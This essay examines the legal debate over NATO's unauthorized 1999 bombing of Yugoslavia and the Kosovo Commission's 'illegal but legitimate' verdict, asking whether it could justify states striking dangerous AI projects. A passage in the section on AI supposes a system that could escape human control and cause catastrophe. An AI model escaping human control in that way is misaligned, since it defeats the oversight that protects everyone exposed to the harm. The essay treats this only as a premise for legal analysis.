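# Kosovo 1999 and "illegal but legitimate" force as a model for AI enforcement

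## The law on force and the question about AI

People who call a war or a smaller use of force "illegal but legitimate" believe that a state broke international law by attacking another but was right to attack. The phrase became famous in 2000, when the Independent International Commission on Kosovo applied it to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council had not authorized. Since 2023, several writers have proposed that states should be ready to stop the most dangerous AI projects by force. If the Security Council would not agree to such an attack, its defenders would need a judgment like the one the Commission made about Kosovo.

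### What the Charter forbids and allows

Most of the law on when states may fight is in the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN. Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". It makes no exception for good causes. Because the ban includes threats, an ultimatum can break the law before any force is used.

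The Charter's ban on force has two working exceptions, one of which is self-defense. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States must immediately report any action they take in self-defense to the Council. Lawyers dispute whether a state may act before an attack comes. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, writes in The Strategist's *When may states use force?* (2018) that, to the extent lawyers agree, they would allow a proportionate strike when the evidence of an imminent attack is overwhelming, but not a preventive strike against a more distant danger.

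The other exception is authorization by the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications. It may turn to armed force under Article 42 if it considers that these measures have failed or would fail, so it need not try them first. A finding that a threat exists does not by itself allow any state to attack, because the Council must decide separately to authorize force.

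The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as one. Article 2(7) normally keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Nothing in the text would prevent the Council from treating a computing project as a threat to the peace and ordering it stopped, if enough members agreed.

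States cannot get around the Security Council by acting through an alliance, however large. Under Article 53, the Council may use regional organizations for enforcement, but they may not take enforcement action without its authorization, apart from a leftover clause about the enemy states of the Second World War. Without that authorization, allies may otherwise use force only to defend themselves or one another against an armed attack, under Article 51.

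Authorization takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and Article 27 requires that these include "the concurring votes of the permanent members": China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, but its vote against does, which is the veto. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is dealing with peaceful settlement, not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. It can also veto action against a friendly government. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, counts eight consecutive vetoes that Russia had used by 2017 to shield the Syrian government, in his essay *Humanitarian Intervention* (2017).

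### The General Assembly's fallback

After a veto in the Security Council, the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can still discuss a question of peace and security and make non-binding recommendations by a two-thirds majority. But Article 11 of the UN Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question that needs action to the Council, and Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions in relation to it.

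In 1950, after the permanent members of the Security Council had split over military action in Korea, the General Assembly adopted a procedure for such deadlocks. Under the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), the Assembly takes up a matter immediately if a lack of unanimity among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not sitting, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. A majority of UN members or nine members of the Council can call the session. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024), part of a handbook on the Assembly's practice, explains that the Council's request counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

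Under the resolution, the Assembly may then recommend armed force only "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression". For a mere threat to the peace, it may recommend only other collective measures. A 1950 American draft, published in the US State Department's historical papers, provided for armed force "when necessary" without requiring a breach or act of aggression, so the text was narrowed before it was adopted.

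The condition matters when the harm has not yet happened. An AI project that has hurt nobody abroad looks like a threat to the peace but hardly like a breach of it. The Assembly wrote the condition and could arguably remove it, but even then it could only recommend force. The procedure gave the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter, as United Nations University notes, and the Charter gives the Council the power to decide on force. A recommendation from two-thirds of the voting governments would give a coalition a great deal of political cover, but it would probably not make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

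Lawyers also disagree about what triggers the procedure. Larry Johnson, in *Uniting for Peace* (2014), reads the resolution as requiring a permanent member to have vetoed a draft that had the necessary nine votes. Most scholars consider the threat of a veto enough, and that is also the general practice. On Johnson's reading, a coalition that expected to lose in the Council would have to put its resolution to a public vote there before going to the Assembly. An analysis in The Global Observatory argues that the procedure itself contradicts the Charter, because it lets the Assembly decide when the Council has failed. It proposes that only the Council be able to refer a matter to the Assembly, by nine votes and without a veto.

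By August 2024 the Assembly had held eleven emergency special sessions. Several concerned attacks by permanent members: Britain and France at Suez in 1956, the Soviet Union in Hungary the same year and later in Afghanistan, and Russia in Ukraine from 2022. In each of these cases the Assembly called for the troops to leave but did not recommend that other states fight them. Across the eleven sessions, it came closest to endorsing war in 1981, when it called for military support for the liberation of Namibia from South African control. Neither the Council nor the Assembly invoked the procedure over NATO's campaign in 1999.

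### Legality, legitimacy and excuse

Legality here means conformity with these rules. Legitimacy is the broader question of whether an act is justified, or widely accepted as justified, on moral and political grounds. An act can have either one without the other. Evans gives the 2011 intervention in Libya as an example of lawful force that lost its legitimacy. The Council had authorized it, but it lost support as other states came to think that the intervening powers had moved from protecting civilians to overthrowing the government. Kosovo is the standard example of force that was illegal but legitimate.

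Evans also reports wide, informal agreement on five tests of legitimacy: whether the danger is serious enough, whether the main purpose of the attack is to avert it, whether anything short of force would work, whether the attackers are using the least force necessary, and whether they are likely to do more good than harm. No treaty contains these tests. No court has the job of applying them to every war, and governments mostly judge one another.

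People who defend an unauthorized attack often fail to separate three claims: that it was lawful, that it was unlawful but excusable, and that the law should change to permit such attacks. NATO left its own claim vague in 1999 and, as Franchini and Tzanakopoulos point out in *The Kosovo Crisis*, offered no fully articulated legal argument. The vagueness matters because each claim needs different support and leaves the law in a different state for the next attacker.

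Jure Vidmar, in Maastricht University's *Excusing illegal use of force*, uses the word "justification" for an exception that the law itself recognizes. Anyone who calls an attack lawful is claiming such an exception. The Charter's justifications are self-defense and Council authorization. Lawyers for the American and British governments have at times argued for another, which would permit force against mass atrocities. They draw it from customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. Evans answers that such arguments "have no legs" without significant international consensus. Koh wants the law to allow some humanitarian interventions but concedes that most scholars think they are always illegal.

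An excuse leaves an act unlawful and affects only the blame. Vidmar borrows the lawyer Vaughan Lowe's example of drivers who speed to the hospital in an emergency. A legal system can allow such drivers to speed, or it can keep the limit for everyone and decline to prosecute those who had a good enough reason. Vidmar favors keeping the limit, since a looser rule may lead more people to disobey it. Evans describes a driver who runs a red light while his wife is about to give birth in the back seat. In court he enters a "plea in mitigation": he admits the breach, accepts that the law applies to him, promises not to make a habit of it and asks that any penalty reflect the circumstances. The comparison with states is weakest on who hears the plea, because it is mostly other governments, and Vidmar worries that they may accept each other's excuses too easily.

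Vidmar classifies "illegal but legitimate" as a legal excuse. Morally, calling an attack legitimate goes further than a plea in mitigation, because it means that the attackers did right, and a person can forgive an act without thinking it right. Cassese (1999), then a judge at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, wrote in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* that NATO's resort to force was ethically justified but contrary to international law as it then stood.

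Lawyers were already disagreeing that year about how much damage such a breach does. The German jurist Bruno Simma, in *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999), saw only "a thin red line" between NATO's action and legality. He advised spelling out what made the case distinctive, so that it would carry less weight as a precedent, and never turning the exception into a policy. Cassese considered the breach serious and doubted that it could be kept exceptional. He asked what would restrain the next group that believes in its cause, once powerful states find that they can escape the Charter with no censure except from public opinion.

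That worry led Cassese to argue that the breach might in time become a new customary rule with strict conditions. There would have to be crimes against humanity, a Security Council paralyzed by disagreement or a veto, and no peaceful means left to try. A group of states would have to act together, with most UN members at least not opposing it, and stop once the atrocities stopped. Cassese did not say that this rule existed in 1999. Formally amending the UN Charter offers reformers less hope, because all five permanent members of the Council must ratify any amendment.

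Koh wants lawyers to draft the new rule now, as a defense that states could plead if they met a demanding test. He observes that nobody was content to call interracial marriage "illegal but legitimate"; people who thought it right worked to legalize it. This is a fair objection to treating the Kosovo verdict as a permanent answer. But the same essay shows how easily a call for better law merges with a claim about existing law, because Koh also defends his tentative view that the American missile strikes on Syria in April 2017 were not illegal under current rules. Vidmar fears this shift from "illegal but legitimate" to "legal because it is legitimate". An attacker that pleads an excuse concedes the breach, and on Vidmar's account the attack then cannot serve as evidence of a new exception. If the attacker instead claims a right and other states go along, the ban on force may narrow.

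### The question about AI

Suppose a laboratory is building an AI system that other governments believe could escape human control and cause a catastrophe far beyond the country where it runs. Those governments ask the Security Council to act, but a permanent member vetoes the resolution. A coalition then bombs the data centers. Nobody has attacked the coalition's members, so Article 51 covers the bombing only on a very stretched reading of self-defense. The Council has not authorized it, the coalition's alliance cannot authorize it, and the Uniting for Peace resolution does not provide for force against a mere threat. The attack is illegal on the ordinary reading of the law, but could the rest of the world still judge it right?

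The United States and China are the leading AI powers and the countries most likely to host a dangerous AI project. As permanent members of the Security Council, each can veto any authorization to stop such a project. Either might also use its veto to protect a project elsewhere, as Russia did for Syria. A permanent member that joined a coalition attacking a project could also veto any resolution condemning the coalition.

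Yugoslavia in 1999 had no Security Council veto and no nuclear weapons. Evans argues that intervention against a major power fails the test of consequences, however badly its government behaves, because a full-scale war would cause far more suffering than the intervention could avert. He had Chechnya, Tibet and Xinjiang in mind. Someone who believes that an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will weigh the war against a much larger harm than Evans did, but will have to show that the danger is real and that bombing would remove it.

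The new rules that Cassese and Koh sketched would not, as they stand, help a coalition that struck an AI project. Cassese wrote his for crimes against humanity already under way inside a state, and Koh's test begins with a humanitarian crisis. The coalition would be trying to protect its own people, along with everyone else, from a harm that had not yet happened.

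## 1998 to 1999: NATO's war over Kosovo and the arguments made for it

Kosovo in the 1990s was a province of Serbia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. Serbia and Montenegro were all that remained of Yugoslavia after the wars earlier in the decade. Kosovo had governed itself to varying degrees under the old federation, but the authorities in Belgrade cut back its autonomy after Slobodan Milosevic rose to power in 1987, and they dissolved its assembly in 1990. The Kosovo Albanian leader, Ibrahim Rugova, responded with passive resistance. That strategy seemed to have failed by 1995, when the Dayton agreement ended the war in Bosnia and left Kosovo out. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), until then a minor guerrilla group, began to claim attacks on the Serbian police, who responded with a violent campaign of repression.

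### Fighting and diplomacy before the war

The Security Council first acted on 31 March 1998, at the request of the Contact Group (France, Germany, Italy, Russia, the UK and the US). In Resolution 1160, adopted under Chapter VII, it condemned the Serbian police's excessive force and the KLA's terrorism. It also imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia and called for "meaningful self-administration" for Kosovo. The Council said it would consider "additional measures" if the parties made no progress. China abstained and denied that the situation threatened international peace.

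The fighting grew worse that spring. The Yugoslav army began a large operation against the KLA, which Franchini and Tzanakopoulos say it carried out by targeting Albanian civilians. By the end of May, about 300 people had reportedly died and 12,000 had fled to Albania, and NATO began to consider intervening.

On 23 September, in Resolution 1199, the Council found a threat to peace and security in the region. By the UN Secretary-General's estimate, the fighting had already displaced more than 230,000 people. The Council demanded a ceasefire and the withdrawal of the units repressing civilians, and it warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe". NATO governments later relied heavily on that phrase to argue that the UN itself had recognized the emergency.

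NATO issued a formal warning the next day. On 13 October it ordered air strikes to begin unless Serbian forces withdrew within 96 hours. Milosevic responded to this pressure by agreeing with Richard Holbrooke, the American envoy, to pull back his forces and admit observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Article 2(4) of the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so on the Charter's wording NATO's breach began with this threat, five months before the bombing. Yet on 24 October the Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 1203 and did not mention the threat. Russia and China abstained. Russia said that it expected NATO to rescind its decision immediately, and China said that nothing in the resolution authorized force or the threat of it.

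The truce soon failed, and both sides contributed. As Yugoslav troops withdrew, the KLA used the opening to step up its attacks, and the observers could not contain the fighting. By January 1999 Yugoslav forces were back in large numbers with tanks and heavy artillery. On 15 January they attacked the village of Račak and killed 45 people. OSCE observers found evidence there of extrajudicial killings and the mutilation of unarmed civilians. Two days later the chief prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal tried to enter Kosovo, and border officials turned her away.

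The Contact Group then summoned the Yugoslav government and the Kosovo Albanians to a château at Rambouillet, near Paris. The talks opened on 6 February, and Saariluoma (2004), in *Operation Allied Force*, writes that they failed a month and a half later with no viable peaceful option left. The Yugoslav delegation had refused to sign the proposed agreement. Others have harshly criticized how the Contact Group ran the negotiations. This criticism matters legally as well as historically, because the claim that NATO fought as a last resort depends on Rambouillet having been a real attempt at peace. The OSCE pulled its observers out on 19 March. Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, authorized the air operation on 23 March, and the bombing began the next day.

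### The bombing and its toll

Several NATO governments had expected a campaign of a few days, but it lasted eleven weeks. After four weeks of limited success, the alliance intensified the bombing and extended it to military-industrial targets in Serbia itself. Its pilots stayed at 15,000 feet, which kept them safer but, critics argued, made it harder for them to protect anyone on the ground.

On 3 June two envoys, Martti Ahtisaari for the European Union and Viktor Chernomyrdin for Russia, reached an agreement with Milosevic based on a plan by the G8 group of large economies. Yugoslav troops would leave Kosovo and a multinational force would enter under UN auspices. NATO ended the bombing on 10 June, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 the same day. The resolution welcomed the agreement without condemning or approving the war, set up a UN administration for Kosovo and authorized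 an international military presence there.

The Commission's figures for deaths before the bombing are uncertain but fairly low. *The Kosovo Report* (2000) puts the civilian dead at around 1,000 between February and September 1998, with an unknown but smaller number from then until March 1999. More than 400,000 people had to leave their homes over the whole period. About half of them stayed inside Kosovo, and most of these went back after the October agreement. Human Rights Watch estimated 1,500 to 2,000 dead by March 1999. Its count includes fighters as well as civilians, so the two estimates are broadly consistent.

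The numbers then rose steeply. The Commission estimates that about 10,000 people were killed between 24 March and 19 June, the vast majority of them Kosovo Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. Some 863,000 civilians left Kosovo, and another 590,000 were displaced within it. Most of the suffering people now associate with the war therefore came after NATO had started bombing to prevent it.

Human Rights Watch's *Under Orders* has evidence suggesting that Yugoslavia was preparing an offensive before the bombing, which counts against the view of the war's opponents that the bombing set off the catastrophe. Yugoslavia appointed a new head of Serbian state security and a new army chief of staff in late 1998. Early in 1999 it built up its forces in Kosovo, and there were signs that ethnic Serb civilians were receiving arms. In late February and early March the army and police carried out what the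 government called winter exercises, which secured the road and rail links north into Serbia. This evidence does not show how large the offensive would have been if NATO had stayed out. The Commission left open whether the bombing had provoked the expulsions, but found that it had created the conditions in which Yugoslav forces could carry them out. Defenders of the war therefore rely on a forecast of what those forces would have done without the bombing, and they cannot simply treat the worst of what happened afterwards as proof that the forecast was right.

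NATO's bombs killed civilians too. Outside estimates cluster around 500 dead, while the Yugoslav government claimed many more. In April 1999, during the campaign, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights complained that NATO was the only judge of what it was acceptable to bomb.

### What NATO governments argued

NATO could act only if all nineteen allies agreed, and they approved the bombing without agreeing on why it was lawful. Lord Robertson, who succeeded Solana, later listed the considerations that he said had together given them "a sufficient legal basis". Yugoslavia had not complied with the Council's resolutions. The UN Secretary-General had warned of a humanitarian disaster, which Yugoslavia's failure to seek a peaceful settlement made likely. The Council was unlikely to pass another resolution soon, and the crisis endangered the region. Robertson did not explain which of these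 was supposed to make the attack legal, or how reasons that were insufficient individually could be sufficient together.

This was probably deliberate. Michael Matheson, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, explained afterwards that many NATO states, including the US, had never accepted humanitarian intervention as a legal basis for war. Citing a unique combination of factors let them go ahead without creating a doctrine that others might later misuse.

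Britain was less cautious. Its ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, told the Security Council on 24 March that the action was legal as an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. He said the allies had tried everything short of force and would use the minimum they judged necessary. Robertson, then the British defence secretary, told Parliament the next day that an "accepted principle" allowed force in such extreme circumstances. Most states did not accept it, as their reactions to the war soon showed. The Dutch government had hinted at a similar principle in a letter to its parliament the previous October. President Clinton spoke of a moral imperative and the need to prevent a wider war, but said little about the law.

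France relied instead on the Security Council's resolutions. Its foreign ministry argued that they had been passed under Chapter VII, that Yugoslavia had met none of the obligations in them, and that force had therefore become inevitable. Lawyers call this implied authorization, and it is a weak argument. When the Council wants to permit force, it tells states to use "all necessary means", as it did over Kuwait in 1990 and Haiti in 1994. In 1998 it said only that it would consider additional measures, which left the choice of measures to the Council. Guicherd notes in *International Law and the War in Kosovo* that the Council had found a threat to peace in several earlier cases without proposing a military solution. Russia and China also said when the Council voted that they were not authorizing force, and no other member contradicted them. If NATO could read permission into resolutions adopted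 on those terms, a permanent member that opposed a war would have good reason to veto even mild criticism of the state involved.

Regional stability was a serious reason for acting, but it gave the allies no better legal basis. They feared that refugees and fighting would spread into Albania, Macedonia and Bosnia. But the Security Council's powers over such threats do not pass to a country's neighbors when the Council fails to use them. Simma pointed out that a mass influx of refugees is also not an armed attack. None of the governments claimed self-defense, although some members of NATO's parliamentary assembly had proposed stretching it to cover the defense of "common interests and values".

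Some allies were visibly uneasy. Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, had told his parliament in October 1998 that NATO's decision must not become a precedent, and the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, called Kosovo an exception. The Italian foreign minister, Lamberto Dini, admitted during the bombing that the allies had no agreed legal basis for missions of this kind. Greece stayed out of the military operation and repeatedly asked for the strikes to stop, but never used its power to halt them.

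Belgium made the most explicit case, because Yugoslavia had taken it to court. On 10 May 1999 its lawyers told the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, that the Council's resolutions gave the intervention an unchallengeable basis. They went further, arguing that NATO had acted to protect values that belong to *jus cogens*, the small body of rules from which no state may depart, and to prevent a catastrophe that the Council had foreseen. They said NATO did not want Yugoslavia's territory or threaten its independence, so the bombing was compatible with Article 2(4), which refers to force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence". They cited as precedents India's intervention in East Pakistan, Tanzania's in Uganda, Vietnam's in Cambodia, and interventions by West African states in Liberia and Sierra Leone. They also pleaded necessity.

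Belgium's argument was an honest attempt to say what the other allies had only implied, but most of it does not hold up. The Charter's drafting history shows that the words about territory and independence were not meant to narrow the ban on force, and the International Court had rejected a similar reading in 1949, in the first case it decided. Bombing a country for eleven weeks to change how it governs one of its provinces is also hard to reconcile with respecting its independence. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos find that the intervening states in Belgium's precedents had claimed some version of self-defense at the time and mentioned humanitarian aims only to make their case more appealing. Belgium also pleaded necessity, which Vidmar counts as an excuse rather than a justification. Lawyers often plead in the alternative, and Belgium was entitled to, but a court that accepted only the necessity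 argument would have found that Belgium had broken the law.

### The Council, the Court and other governments

Two days after the bombing began, Russia put a draft resolution to the Security Council, with Belarus and India as co-sponsors. The draft called NATO's action a flagrant violation of the ban on force. Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against it.

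NATO governments and their supporters have put great weight on this vote. The count is more revealing because the US, Britain and France would have vetoed the draft anyway. Members who thought the war plainly criminal could have said so at no risk of stopping it, and only three did. Five of the twelve votes against came from NATO members, and the other seven came from countries that were not defending their own conduct.

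Those seven were not necessarily endorsing the war. Slovenia and Malaysia objected that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations. Argentina and Gabon voted against it although, by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos's account, both had opposed the attacks in the Council two days earlier. A government could think the bombing unlawful and still refuse to support a text that blamed only NATO while Yugoslav forces were emptying Kosovo's towns. The Council does not decide whether an attack is legal by failing to condemn it. But the vote does show that most members saw this war as different from ordinary aggression, since it is hard to imagine twelve of them voting against a resolution that condemned a war of conquest.

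Outside the Council, the response was mostly hostile. India called the bombing unprovoked aggression, and Ukraine, Belarus and Cuba disputed its legality. The Rio Group of Latin American states regretted that NATO had acted without the authorization that Article 53 requires of regional organizations. On 9 April the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, reaffirmed the Council's primary responsibility for peace and called for an immediate end to all hostilities. European Union governments, many of them also NATO members, however, spoke of a moral obligation to act.

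On the first day of the bombing, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that force may sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace, but that the Security Council should be involved in any decision to use it. He was more critical in his annual report later that year, writing that enforcement without the Council's authorization threatened the core of the security system that the Charter had created.

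Some lawyers have argued that the Security Council approved the war afterwards through Resolution 1244, because in taking over the administration of Kosovo it accepted the situation NATO had created by force. The French jurist Alain Pellet thought the Council would hardly have endorsed the results of a crime. But the Council often has to work with situations that somebody has created illegally. And although it had commended the West African states in 1992 for their efforts in Liberia, it did not commend NATO.

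In late April 1999, Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members separately at the International Court of Justice for unlawful use of force and for genocide, and asked for emergency orders to stop the bombing. The Court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. On 2 June it refused the emergency orders because it did not see enough sign, even on a first look, that it had jurisdiction over any of the ten. It struck some cases off immediately, including the one against the US, and dismissed the rest in 2004 after hearing the preliminary objections. So no judge ever ruled on whether the war was legal, or on Belgium's argument. In the 1999 orders, however, the judges said they were "profoundly concerned" about the use of force, which they said raised very serious issues of international law. They also reminded the parties that they remained responsible for unlawful acts whether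 or not they accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

### The lawyers' answers

No court had ruled on whether the war was legal, so lawyers argued about it in journals, especially the *European Journal of International Law*, which published Simma's article and Cassese's reply together in 1999. Both men thought NATO had broken the law, but they disagreed about what should follow.

Simma thought NATO had come close to acting legally because it tied its demands to the Security Council's resolutions wherever it could and tried to show that it was acting alone as little as possible. In doing so, NATO still respected the rule it was breaking. Like Simma, the German and French governments wanted the case to remain an exception.

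States that claim an exception cannot control how others use it. The Oxford lawyer Vaughan Lowe argued to a British parliamentary committee that if NATO called Kosovo one of a kind, other states would take it as a precedent for using force whenever they could say the same of their own situation. They might do so in cases that NATO considered wholly unjustified, and Russia, for one, later did. Simma's advice to spell out what made the case distinctive is the best available reply, because other states would find a detailed list of conditions harder to reuse than a bare claim to be exceptional. NATO's governments never supplied such a list. It is also hard to measure how close the war came to being legal, because its legality depended entirely on the consent of Russia and China, and both had said in advance that they did not consent.

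Cassese thought the breach was more serious than that. States that had broken the Charter before had at least claimed self-defense, however dishonestly, whereas NATO had offered no justification based on the Charter. He preferred to ask what rule the war might produce, and he believed that Kosovo came close to meeting the strict conditions he proposed for one. Yugoslavia had defied the Council for years, and its forces had committed grave abuses. Negotiations at Rambouillet and later in Paris had failed. Nineteen states had freely decided to act, so no single dominant power had imposed the decision. Most UN members had not strongly opposed it.

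His case for the last of these was weak. He cited the vote of 26 March and noted that no state had asked for an urgent meeting of the General Assembly. He also described the Council's three resolutions of 1998 as unanimous, although China had abstained on the first and both Russia and China had abstained on the third. The Non-Aligned Movement's statement can be read as restrained, since it called on all sides to end hostilities and did not accuse NATO of breaking the law. But in September 1999 the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, speaking for 132 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

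A new customary rule also requires states to believe they are exercising a legal right, and the allies' caution about claiming one weakens the case for such a rule. Only Britain and Belgium clearly claimed a right, while the Netherlands did so less clearly. A government can cite humanitarian motives without claiming that the law permits its action. Saariluoma holds that humanitarian intervention has acquired its own basis in customary law, but it is difficult to identify the states whose beliefs would have established it. Many lawyers also regard the ban on force as part of *jus cogens*, so an exception would need the same near-universal acceptance as the ban. Cassese returned to the question within months and concluded that it was premature to speak of a new rule.

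Cassese's conditions also need someone to apply them. If each coalition decides for itself whether a massacre is grave enough and whether diplomacy has been exhausted, the law restrains very little. But if the Council decides, a permanent member can use its veto earlier, to block a finding that the conditions are met. Cassese admitted that states might abuse his conditions, but he thought escalation was a greater danger, because a permanent member whose interests suffered might respond to an intervention with force of its own. NATO's summit statement of 24 April 1999 also worried him, because in it the allies acknowledged the Council's primary responsibility for peace but did not say when they would feel free to act without it.

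Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, argued in *When, If Ever, May States Deploy Military Force* (2001) that the Council and the General Assembly already act as juries, deciding whether unauthorized force was justified. The Charter's founders had promised that the UN would protect states with its own forces, but that promise had failed, and UN bodies had since judged unauthorized attacks case by case. They said nothing about Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin and mildly reprimanded India over Bangladesh, but they condemned the American invasion of Grenada and refused for years to accept the results of Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. On this reading, the defeat of the Russian draft and the UN's readiness to administer Kosovo were close to an acquittal of NATO.

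In his book *Recourse to Force* (2002), Franck described such attacks as illegal but justifiable. The chapter's title, *What, eat the cabin boy?*, alludes to an English case of 1884 in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a boy to survive. The court convicted them of murder, and the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison. Applying the same mitigation to Kosovo would mean that NATO was guilty but deserved only a nominal penalty, or none.

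Franck's account describes governments' behavior better than either of the others does, and it lets a person condemn the breach without treating every breach as equally bad. Its weakness is the jury, since three of the defendants in 1999 sat on the Security Council and could veto the verdict. Silence from such a body may mean approval, fear or lack of interest, and Franck's own examples show how hard it is to tell which. He lists Turkey's invasion of Cyprus among the attacks that the UN declined to censure, but elsewhere in the same essay he says the UN still refuses to legitimate the Turkish presence there. He also thinks the jury got Cambodia wrong, since Vietnam had removed a government that was murdering its own people. That is a reasonable moral judgment, but it means that the UN's reaction cannot be what makes an intervention justified. Unlike the sailors of 1884, who stood trial and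 went to prison, NATO's governments never admitted a breach, and some insisted that there had been none.

Franck's most practical point is that juries respond to facts, and in March 1999 the facts about Kosovo reached the UN in a disorganized form because the OSCE's observers had just left. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, a UN team in Seoul had reported firsthand, and the Council responded quickly. A credible and timely report on Kosovo might not have prevented a Russian or Chinese veto, Franck conceded, but it would have made one politically harder to cast. It would also have helped NATO take its case to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The allies never tried this, so nobody knows whether they would have won two-thirds of the votes there.

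Most lawyers who have written about the war consider it illegal, and many of them end their analysis there. Momtaz (2000), in *NATO's "humanitarian intervention" in Kosovo*, concluded from the law and from state practice since 1945 that the Charter does not allow humanitarian intervention. Ian Brownlie, who argued Yugoslavia's case at the International Court, surveyed the writing from before Kosovo and found that only a minority of authors favored a right of humanitarian intervention. He also denied that a campaign of high-altitude bombing could count as humanitarian. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos argue that, because so many states objected, Kosovo is strong evidence that no such right existed in 1999, rather than a precedent for one.

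The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo and NATO*, written for members of the US Congress, cautions that whether the war was legal depends on what one assumes. If the UN Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, NATO broke the law. Without that assumption, other conclusions are possible. This is correct, but anyone who rejects the assumption has much more to prove, because it follows the Charter's text and matches what most governments said in 1999.

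The best supported reading of the law at the time is therefore that the war was simply illegal. That reading gives a government very little guidance on what to do when the Council is blocked and people are dying. Annan raised this problem at the General Assembly in September 1999, using Rwanda as his example. He asked whether a coalition ready to defend the Tutsi in 1994 should have stood aside if the Council had not promptly authorized it to act. He also asked the war's supporters what would stop others from citing Kosovo as a precedent when there was no clear criterion for deciding who could invoke it, or when.

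## 2000: The Independent Commission's verdict and its tests of legitimacy

When Annan asked for criteria in September 1999, a commission he had endorsed was just starting to develop some. Göran Persson, the Swedish prime minister, had announced it that August because he saw no independent analysis of the war and no real effort to learn from it. Sweden chose only the two chairs, who invited eleven others to serve in a personal capacity. One chair, Richard Goldstone, was a judge on South Africa's Constitutional Court and had been chief prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The other, Carl Tham, was a former Swedish education minister.

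Most of the biographies in the Independent International Commission on Kosovo's *Annexes* are of lawyers, scholars and journalists, among them the Princeton international lawyer Richard Falk and the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff. The Palestinian politician Hanan Ashrawi and the Russian diplomat Oleg Grinevsky attended only the first meeting and are not associated with the findings. Of the eleven remaining members, counting the chairs, seven came from NATO countries. The Commission overstated its diversity when it described itself as made up of citizens of many non-Western societies, since it had one member each from Benin, Japan and South Africa. Grinevsky's departure mattered most, because the verdict depended partly on how to judge an expected Russian veto.

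The Commission had no official powers, and its findings bound nobody, as Naegele (2000) reported for Radio Free Europe. Its verdict has only the authority of its arguments and of the people who made them. Much of its money came from the Swedish government and some from Canada, a NATO member. It worked from public documents and interviews, and it consulted people including Ahtisaari and Chernomyrdin, who had negotiated the end of the bombing. The US State Department offered to help only if the Commission looked solely at Yugoslav abuses. Yugoslavia refused to help and accused Goldstone of bias against Serbs. These responses, and the amount of criticism of NATO in the finished text, support the Commission's claim to independence.

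The Commission gave its report to Annan on 23 October 2000. Naegele's news story led with the recommendation that Kosovo become conditionally independent, outside Yugoslavia but under international supervision. It covered the Commission's verdict on the war, later famous as "illegal but legitimate", near the end.

### Illegal, but justified

The Commission agreed with most of the lawyers who had written about the war that it was illegal. It found no facts to support a claim of self-defense, and nothing in NATO's founding treaty that allowed force except against an attack on a member. It took more seriously the argument, made by defenders of the war, that force used to protect people from their own government serves the UN Charter's aim of promoting human rights. *The Kosovo Report* answered that the drafters of 1945 had made the ban on force a core commitment and had deliberately left the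 human rights clauses vague. It read those clauses as aspirations that gave no state a license to enforce them.

The Commission accepted that human rights had gained much more weight since then. The UN had overridden South Africa's claims of sovereignty during the campaign against apartheid, and European states had let their citizens take complaints to an international court. Annan and his two predecessors held that sovereignty no longer protected severely abusive governments as fully. The Commission thought these changes brought humanitarian intervention closer to the spirit of the Charter, but not within its text.

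The Commission also considered treating legality as a matter of degree. On that view, the Security Council's prewar resolutions, the defeat of the Russian draft and Resolution 1244 would count in NATO's favor, while the ambiguous negotiations, the exclusive reliance on air power and the West's unclear relationship with the KLA would count against it. The Commission admitted that its discussion of legality in the chapter on law ended inconclusively. In the summary and conclusion, it stated much more firmly that the war was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand. The firmer position is better, because votes taken after an attack has begun cannot supply the permission it lacked at the start.

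In its summary, the Commission nevertheless judged the war justified, because all diplomatic avenues had been exhausted and the intervention had freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. In the chapter on law, it argued that Serbian oppression in Kosovo, the recent ethnic cleansing in Bosnia and the world's inaction over Rwanda together created a strong moral and political duty to protect the Kosovo Albanians. Diplomacy had failed to protect them reliably, so in its view the only choices left were to do nothing or to intervene through NATO. In its conclusion, the Commission added that without the war, Kosovo would still have been under Serbian rule in 2000 and in the middle of a bloody civil war.

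The Commission's verdict depends on whether diplomacy had run out and whether the war freed anyone. A government can try to judge the first before a war but learns the second only afterwards, so a coalition planning an attack could not have relied on the verdict in advance.

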